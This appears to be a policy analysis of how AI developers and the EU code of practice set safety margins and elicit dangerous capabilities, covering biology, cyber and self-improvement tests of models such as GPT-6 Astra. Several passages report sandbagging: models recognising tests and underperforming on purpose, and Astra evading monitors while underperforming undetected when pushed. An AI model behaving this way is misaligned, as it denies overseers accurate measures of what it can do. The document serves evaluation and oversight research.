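Google DeepMind tries to give models appropriate scaffolds, computation for reasoning and other aids, to assess the systems people will probably build with them. The measured score therefore includes some of the gains that would otherwise come after testing. But its framework does not require web access, stored documents or any particular token budget. A closed-book test could satisfy the framework if staff considered the conditions appropriate, and the alert threshold would then also have to allow for what users could do by looking things up.

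Google DeepMind says its tests in areas such as weapons should be conservative, because outsiders may try much harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google itself. It can therefore check whether its own work is speeding up, in addition to running tests. The speed of that work is good evidence of what the model can do today, because staff have every tool they want and a strong incentive to succeed. It is weaker evidence of what the same model could do in a few months, since staff may discover better ways to use it.

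Both companies also consider rivals' models when deciding how much risk to accept. In judging whether its protections are adequate, Google DeepMind may consider whether a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker protections. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out such comparisons because it feared a race to the bottom. It now allows arguments based on how much risk its own models add, but if such an argument plays a major part in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These comparisons can lead a company to release a model with no margin left, because they change how much risk it will accept rather than its estimate of what the model can do.

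A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment and providing limited outside accountability. That criticism matters more without a compute interval, because outsiders can't easily check whether a buffer is "adequate" or an aid "appropriate". With an interval, they could have asked whether the company had tested a model after a sixfold increase in compute.

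Published model reports can fill some of this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation and describes testing by independent organisations. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels. It also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Neither a compute interval nor an alert threshold protects against such underperformance, because both depend on test scores reflecting what the model can do.

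Google also restricted access to the model. On 30 September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under the framework, a small private release may count as substantially less risky than a public one. A smaller group of users is less likely to find a dangerous technique that the testers missed, and if someone does, Google can still withdraw access. A restricted release can therefore reasonably have a smaller margin than a public one, as long as nobody steals the weights.

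## OpenAI's treatment of test results as a lower bound

Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, OpenAI tests a model, assumes that users may get more capability out of it than the testers did, and then judges whether to treat the model as having reached a threshold. The framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's 6x buffer.

OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework as a set of processes to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), concentrates on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer covers persuasion, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for dropping it unconvincing. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices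 create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all of the engineering work without a person.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that a lower bound is the wrong kind of result because testing is meant to find out how dangerous a model could be at most. The clearance rule also requires a developer to estimate g, the later gain, before clearing a model. By calling its results a lower bound, OpenAI acknowledges that g is greater than zero, but this description gives no indication of how large g might be.

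Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) make a broader complaint in their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A policy that leaves so much to judgment is only as cautious as the people who apply it, so OpenAI's decisions about particular models are better evidence of its caution than the policy's wording. OpenAI continued to make those decisions under the same framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on new legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

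### ChatGPT agent and the High rating in biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that can act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High in biology. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Uncertainty about the product's capabilities had the same effect as a safety margin, as it had for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. A developer that waited for proof from a laboratory trial would have treated the product as below the High capability threshold for months.

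Like Anthropic, OpenAI had already prepared. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if caution meant a long delay, or how close a model must be to High before OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

OpenAI still describes the High rating as a precaution. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that further laboratory trials with people may change the rating.

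### What GPT-6 Astra could use

The system card describes some of Astra's test conditions in more detail than others. In the table, "not stated" means that OpenAI did not specify the condition in its description of the test.

| Test | Web access | What the model received | Protection against known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology, High** | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | Not stated | Questions, some with images | Not stated |
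| ProtocolQA | Not stated | A faulty protocol and its result | Not stated; the original protocols are published |
| Tacit knowledge | Not stated | Multiple-choice questions | Unpublished questions |
| TroubleshootingBench | Not stated | A faulty protocol and its result | Protocols that are not online |
| **Biology, Critical** | | | |
| AAV packaging | On | 5,000 labelled sequences, Python | Scored on 1,100 other sequences |
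| SHP2 mutations | Not stated | Results for about half the mutations | Unpublished data |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Not stated | Not stated in detail | Unpublished data |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Not stated | Genomes, earlier observations, biological AI models | Unpublished data |
| **Cybersecurity** | | | |
| ExploitBench | Not stated | Source code, the repair, a bug description, tools | None; OpenAI suspects contamination |
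| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Not stated | Not stated in detail | Flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| SEC-bench Pro | Not stated | Not stated in detail | A second agent checked the cause of each crash |
| ExploitGym | Off | Source code, a description, an input that triggers the bug | A judge checked that the exploit used the intended flaw |
| SRE-Bench | Not stated | Compiled programs without source code | Privately written programs |
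| Sandbox Bench | Not stated | Source code, isolated environments | All but one of the flaws were unknown |
| Expert-supervised attacks | On | Source code, tools, up to 64 subagents | The model had to find unknown flaws |
| Irregular's tests | Off | Not stated in detail | Not stated |
| **Self-improvement** | | | |
| Research debugging | Not stated | Not stated in detail | Bugs from OpenAI's own experiments |
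| KernelGen 1P | Not stated | Reference materials, development tools, tests | Not stated |
| NanoGPT | Not stated | Training code, one graphics processor | Not stated |
| PostTrainBench Lite | On | A base model, stored datasets, one graphics processor | A judge gave cheating a score of zero |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Not stated | Competition data, up to three trial submissions | Newer competitions replaced some older ones |

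OpenAI specifies web access for only five of the 21 entries and does not name a blocked website for any of them. For the other 16, a reader cannot tell whether the score already reflects information that a user could look up.

This matters most for ProtocolQA, in which the model has to explain why a laboratory procedure failed. The questions use published procedures with serious errors added. A model with web access might find the original procedure and compare it with the altered one. Without web access, the model has to spot the error from what it learned in training. Astra fell short of the threshold on this test, so web access could have changed the result. The threshold comes from 19 scientists with PhDs, and OpenAI doesn't state whether they could look things up either.

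### Refusals counted as successes

OpenAI makes one numerical allowance for weak elicitation. On the tests for the High biology threshold, it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer and calls the result a conservative upper bound.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
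| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment decided the result on the tacit-knowledge test, which asks about things people usually learn only by working in a field. Judging from the two scores, Astra declined or only partly answered 16 of the 60 questions. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, so OpenAI's conclusion is probably right unless those 16 were much harder.

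SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, instead corrects for refusals by leaving out the refused questions. On the tacit-knowledge test, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model scores above the threshold with either method, but a model closer to the threshold could score above it with only one.

The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals and doesn't account for better prompts, web access or chance. On ProtocolQA, Astra's adjusted score is 8.6 points below the threshold, but two standard errors on a test of 108 questions come to almost 10 points, so a developer could not use this result alone to show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI did not try to, since Astra's scores on the other three tests were above their thresholds and OpenAI kept the High rating.

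Counting refusals as successes also makes models harder to compare. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to the additional refusals rather than to greater ability.

### The finding that Astra is below Critical in biology

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used low scores to argue that a model lacks an ability, a use of a lower bound disputed in the critique of the framework. OpenAI ran four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments. Astra missed the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards. Each score below is the better of the results from Astra and its helpful-only version.

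| What the model predicts | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect the human protein SHP2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus and a plasmid evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI does not add a margin to these scores for later gains. It opens the assessment by warning that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer attempts or a different scaffold could bring out more capability than the tests did. That warning should matter most for a model the developer is about to clear, but here it does not change the result.

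The choice of tasks may provide some of the missing safety margin. Predicting the effect of a known mutation is a narrower problem than designing a dangerous virus, and OpenAI argues that a model that does badly at the first probably cannot do the second. This is an inability argument of the kind that Goemans and colleagues describe. Someone trying to create such a virus would also face other obstacles, such as thinking of a workable new threat and building it in a laboratory.

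But nobody has measured how much easier the substitute tasks are. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for three of the four tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also calls the AAV threshold preliminary. On that test, a simple baseline built on an older protein model scores 0.288. Astra has therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the baseline and the threshold, and a fairly modest improvement in how people use it could close the rest. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so a much stronger general model made no progress on this task.

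One test that OpenAI is retiring shows how misleading a low score can be. Testers gave the model five candidate proteins but did not tell it that only one bound to the target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the test gave credit for naming the one correct protein, a model that picked at random would score about 20%. Scores this low probably reflect how the models approached the question more than what they knew about proteins. The test also revealed its answer format to some earlier versions of the model, which inferred that only one candidate was correct from a setting name that included "single_true".

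A model could also score low on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it managed to underperform on tests undetected. This does not show that Astra did so in the biology tests, where nobody had asked it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the same concern about Astra's successor, which showed more signs of recognising tests. He doubts that the successor deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident.

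For that successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added exploratory tests that rely even more on unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of one, in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model cannot find these answers online, but 21 results are enough to detect only large differences between models.

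### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI was more cautious about Astra's cyber abilities. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training.

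On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. For those 25 days, uncertainty had again served as a safety margin, but this time it contributed to delays in parts of the model's development and release, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Not all of the delay came from the new finding, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

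A lower bound was enough for the September decision, but OpenAI first had to check that the scores were not inflated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled from training instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

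The most informative tests required the model to find unknown flaws, so it could not look up the answer online. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it web access, source code and ordinary security tools. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. A test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A skilled attacker who gave the model ideas might succeed faster, so these results are a lower bound on what a person and the model could do together.

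Two products are not "many" systems, however. Irregular tested Astra without internet access, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited this result. OpenAI gave more weight to its own tests, which used the highest reasoning setting and many subagents. This is consistent with treating each test as a lower bound, because a failure in one setup does not cancel a success in another. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a December result that later supported the rating.

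### Self-improvement and the next model

OpenAI concluded in September that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. One piece of evidence was Astra's score of 78.05% on 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI describes the score as below its threshold. On a test this small, two standard errors are about 13 points, so the score alone would show that Astra's ability is below the threshold only if the threshold were above about 91%.

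Some test conditions also limited the score. PostTrainBench Lite, in which a model improves a smaller model by further training, allows five hours instead of the full version's ten. The judge scores cheating as zero, which may understate what the model can do, as discarding suspect passes did for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI does not publish an adjustment for the shorter time limit or the zeros.

As at Google DeepMind, the elicitation gap may be smaller for AI research than for biology, because outsiders are unlikely to get more out of the model than the company's own staff. But OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement when it released the model on 17 November, only 75 days after publishing the first Astra system card. The newer model has new abilities, so this does not show that the September rating was wrong, but it does suggest that the first Astra may have been close to the threshold.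 A published estimate of the distance would have given outsiders some warning.

### Which model the results describe

A capability score is a lower bound only for the model the testers used. Critics of OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, objected that its results described neither the released model nor the best use people could make of it. If a company tests a model at an ordinary setting but also sells a setting that reasons for longer, the safety margin has to cover the gain from longer reasoning, which customers can buy on the day of release.

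This problem recurred in 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, which the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained how it used other results as a proxy for the Pro version. Readers therefore at least know about the substitution, but a proxy with less reasoning time would still understate what Pro can do.

OpenAI's reporting on Astra is more specific. The company ran the browser and operating-system attacks at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, and it reports when a score comes from a helpful-only version of the model. Its public record of changes to the system card includes a correction to health results obtained with the wrong settings. OpenAI also notes that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

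A model's configuration during testing can change its score by more than any plausible safety margin. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a software flaw. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems, so treating the 2.4% as a measure of ability would understate it by about 90 percentage points. OpenAI labelled its published ExploitBench results as coming from the model with Daybreak Blue access.

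Models can still change between testing and release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the external biology filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the release, and delivered its final report on 13 November. Because the variants shared the same underlying model, the change in safeguards gave no reason to discard the capability results. Those results were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no sudden rise in biological ability.

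## The safety margin required by the European code of practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote its own rules on how to allow for later gains, and each has since changed them. Developers can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter commits them to keeping a safety margin and explaining it to a regulator.

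### What signing the code changes

The chapter covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

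Companies can sign the voluntary code and use it to show that they meet the Act's binding obligations. Those that don't sign must show this in another way. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2025), and Meta declined to sign. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the code informs how the Commission judges the alternatives used by companies like Meta, so the margin clause still matters for them.

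Under the code's terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still find that a signatory had broken the law, for instance because its margin was too small. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it describes the advantage of signing as a presumption of conformity.

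### The margin clause

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers of capability, which work like capability thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin when it applies those tiers. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty.

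| What is uncertain | Examples in the code | Term in the clearance rule |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk | Capability improvements after the assessment | g |
| The assessment | Under-elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments | g and e |
| The safeguards | People get around them or switch them off | None |

The clearance rule has no term for safeguards because it tests whether a model without them is below a threshold. But some current models are above a threshold, and their developers rely on refusals and filters to keep the risk acceptable. For those models, the margin has to allow for the safeguards failing.

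Past accuracy may be the most useful item on the list, because a company can check it. In an invented example, a developer allows 10 points for later gains on each of its last four models, which then gain 8, 12, 13 and 19 points. The allowance was too small for three of the four models, so the developer could hardly call another 10 points appropriate. To know this, it would have had to retest its old models with newer tools, much as METR recommends in its elicitation guidelines.

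The code does not set a number, a unit or a method of calculation for the margin. A signatory may express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate". Two companies whose models have the same score could therefore keep margins of 2 and 20 points, and each could argue that its margin was appropriate.

Each company would have to make that argument in a Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before they place a model on the market. The report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. If a model scores 40 against a threshold of 60 and the company allows 8 points for measurement error, 12 points remain for later gains. The company should tell the AI Office that its argument fails if someone finds a technique that raises the score by 12 points or more. Disclosing this would make even a badly chosen margin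 easier to correct.

Signatories must also define at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that there is always a threshold to measure the distance to. GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level, in cybersecurity. Read literally, the code therefore requires OpenAI to define a further tier for cyber attacks.

The code requires a second margin when a company wants to skip some of the work, such as outside evaluation, on the grounds that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a "negligible" error, and the company must add a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement error and missing information. Small benchmarks are poor evidence that a new model scores no higher, because their measurement error is not negligible. If two models each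 score 40% on separate sets of 100 questions, two standard errors of the difference come to about 14 points.

### A model sold with web search and tested without it

Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to keep the risk of under-elicitation low and to stop a model from deliberately underperforming. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do. It must also match the conditions in which the signatories expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

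Suppose a company sells a model with built-in web search, but all the biology tests in its full pre-release assessment are closed-book. On the plain wording of the appendix, those tests would not comply, because search is part of the planned product and someone who buys the product to misuse it can search too.

The code makes elicitation and the safety margin separate duties, so a signatory must first supply the tools and then keep a margin for whatever its testers still missed. The company therefore could not comply by adding 15 points to the closed-book score, although the clearance rule would allow that.

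Small changes to the case alter the answer.

| Case | Would the testing comply? |
|---|---|
| Sold with search, with both closed-book and open-book tests | Yes, if the company bases its decision on the open-book scores |
| Sold with search, tested offline with a search tool and a large stored library | Probably, if the library is a good enough substitute for that risk |
| Sold without search, all tests closed-book, but customers add search to similar models | No, unless the company can rule out the same use of its own model |
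| A quick closed-book test between full assessments | Yes, because the code exempts these lighter tests from the appendix |

The second case matters most for cyber tests. The code calls for "equivalent" tool access but does not require the live internet, so a signatory could keep its agents offline, as AISI now does, and store the tools and documents locally. If a company adds web search only after release, that should also prompt a new test, because the code's examples of trigger points for lighter tests include changes in a model's affordances (what it can access and do).

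The appendix does not define the misusers, which is a weakness. For the separate question of protecting model weights from theft, the code describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so that budget would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts at a cyber task. A signatory that assumed a lone amateur with $100 would run a much weaker test and could still claim to have matched its chosen misuser.

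### How signatories have applied the clause

Outsiders can see little of the margins that signatories keep, because the full frameworks and Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies publish summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the framework that OpenAI prepared under the code. Companies' other publications give only indirect evidence. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds resemble the margin in Measure 4.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not include a margin, but its Model Report on the model may.

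Elicitation is easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared companies' published test reports with Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results from five tries per question in some of its weapons tests. Both are ways of giving a model more computation, which the appendix lists among its examples.

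In their Model Reports to the AI Office, signatories must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and how scores changed between test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official reading the report on GPT-6 Astra should therefore be able to learn whether the model had web access, which the public system card mostly omits.

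METR's (2025) example framework, which companies could use as a model, does not give a number for the margin either. In the August 2025 version, a developer applies margins "based on uncertainty levels". The November version lists "appropriate safety margins", which is the code's own wording.

GovAI argues that companies' biological tests are hard to compare because the discretion left to companies lets them use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats. It adds that companies less consistently consider trusted-access programmes, in which approved customers get a model with fewer restrictions. A margin calculated for the public version could be far too small for the version these customers use.

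### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to run its own tests and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser who will support model testing.

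On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their obligations to assess and reduce that risk. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

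None of these steps specifies how large a signatory's margin should be. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed legal reading of the part of the code on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, along with a checklist. Similar guidance on Measure 4.1 could at least set out what a company must report about its margin, such as the unit, the size and the gains it covers.

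Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms, such as what is safe and when a company has tested enough, still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without telling them what to choose. This would be a modest but useful reform for safety margins, because a regulator could question a company that kept a margin of 2 points when its competitors kept 20.

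### The access that outside evaluators need

Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model as well. If a company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any, it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in effect means it needs a larger safety margin.

The code requires "adequate" access for evaluators but leaves much of the detail open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each would let evaluators check more of what the safety margin has to cover.

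| Level | Main access | What evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to the model, including a helpful-only version, and its written reasoning | Whether better prompts and tools raise the score |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and the company's test methods | Gains from further training, with less measurement error |
| 3 | Also the model's internal workings and full internal test reports | Signs of deliberate underperformance, and the company's own results |

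Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum under the code and think companies could offer level 2 today without much security risk. Deeper access could help a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole the evaluator's data, copy the model or defeat its safeguards. They think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see.

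Time is the other constraint. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had a week with the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A week is too short to learn much about later gains. METR considered a month of failed attempts moderately good evidence against huge gains, and the code's 20 business days are about that long. However, a longer period gives the company more time to change the model and release a version that the evaluators did not test.

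The code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than one already assessed. This later access may be more useful for checking a margin, because an evaluator could repeat the original tests six months later with newer tools and measure how much of the margin the resulting gains had used up.

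The AI Office is now considering embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a January workshop on the subject. Embedded evaluators could compare the company's forecasts with the improvements its staff later found. The AI Office has not yet decided how long they should stay, what they should see and whether they could publish a list of the access a company refused. It has also been working on a way to score evaluators' skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

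### American laws and voluntary commitments

California and New York require less detail about tests than the European code does.

| Arrangement | Requires a safety margin? | Requires a description of elicitation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with no set size | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | No |
| White House commitments of 2026 | Not in the terms announced in December | Not in the terms announced in December |

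California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. A company can meet these requirements without mentioning a margin or how it elicited the model's capabilities. But the law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that includes a margin there has to keep to it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California's law and the European code, so a European commitment stated in that document could also have some force in California.

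The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to regulating elicitation. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computation or combining it with other software. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that made it much more like California's law.

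The White House arrangements are voluntary. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could still require a margin or a record of test conditions. Without either requirement, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure even if that procedure allowed it to clear a model on a closed-book score.

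## Whether a margin fixed in advance can be adequate

A developer that uses a safety margin makes one decision before release and then relies on it for months. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedure takes that reliance for granted. A test with a margin is sufficient only if four things are true:

- The developer can measure later gains on the same scale as the test.
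- Those gains have a known upper limit until the next test.
- Testers get nearly as much from the model as its most capable user will.
- The developer can still act if a gain exceeds the limit.

### An average gain can hide a dangerous one

The clearance rule adds g to M, so both must be in the same units. Developers usually convert them to the same units by averaging over many tasks, but a new technique may help with one task far more than with the rest. This matters most when that task is a bottleneck, the step that keeps an attempt from succeeding.

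In this invented example, an attacker has to complete all five steps of an attack. A model succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps and 2% of the time at the fifth. The last column assumes the steps are independent.

| | Four easier steps | Hardest step | Average score | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the test | 90% | 2% | 72.4% | 1.3% |
| After a gain on the easier steps | 100% | 2% | 80.4% | 2.0% |
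| After a gain on the hardest step | 90% | 42% | 80.4% | 27.6% |

Suppose the threshold is an average of 85% and the developer allows 10 points for later gains. The model passes because 72.4 + 10 is less than 85. Both later gains are 8 points, which is within the allowance, but after one the model is still almost useless for the attack, and after the other it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

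A developer can avoid this by testing the bottleneck separately. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment and contrasts it with a relative assessment. In a relative assessment, a developer clears a new model because it scores lower on general benchmarks than a model already judged safe. The Forum acknowledges that two models can do equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, dangerous area. In the example, a developer would set a threshold and a margin for the fifth step alone and watch for new tools that help with it.

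This works only if experts have identified the right bottleneck. In one task of the Active Site biology trial, hands-on work looked like the main obstacle until a second analysis found that many participants had used the wrong materials. A threat simulation, in which people attempt a long sequence of steps with and without the model, does not require anyone to identify the bottleneck beforehand. Testers should also score each step, because recording only whether the whole attempt succeeded does not show how close a failed attempt came.

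### How long a limit can hold

Estimates of later gains vary too much to set a firm limit. For example, SaferAI's forecast ranged from 4 to 40 times more training computation a year. A cautious developer might therefore choose a margin that it expects to hold 95% of the time.

If a margin has a 95% chance of covering the gain in any one interval between tests, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gain exceeds it over ten intervals is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Several developers with several models each would get through ten intervals quickly. The outcomes are probably not independent, since a technique that improves one model often improves others. One discovery could push many models past their margins in the same month.

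The 95% figure also has to come from experience with earlier techniques. A developer that had studied only the prompts and scaffolds of 2023 would have had no data on cyberattacks that run for tens of millions of tokens. Its margin could have been badly wrong even if the developer had calculated it correctly from the 2023 data.

### A small team against millions of users

A model's failure on a task proves only that one prompt did not work in one setup, and nobody can try every prompt. A test team has limited staff and often only a few weeks. After release, millions of people may use the model, and anyone who finds a better method can share it.

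Suppose a dangerous request succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no success. If users make 10 million attempts, about 100 should succeed.

The numbers overstate the users' advantage, because few of them want to cause harm and many will try the same obvious things. A user also has to recognise a success, which is easy when the result is a program they can run but much harder when it is a laboratory protocol that only a specialist could judge.

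Still, testers cannot match users by making more attempts, so they need an advantage that users lack, such as a helpful-only model, some fine-tuning or a much larger token budget. Suppose a model scores 40 with good prompts and 52 after testers fine-tune it. If users of the hosted model later find prompts that raise its score to 49, the testers' figure of 52 already covers the gain. The developer has replaced part of its guess about g with a measurement. This works only if fine-tuning improves the same abilities that users later improve, so the bottleneck problem applies here too.

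It also works only if users cannot do the same thing. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company will release a model's weights. That is sensible, but it only gives testers the same ability as users, who can fine-tune the weights too.

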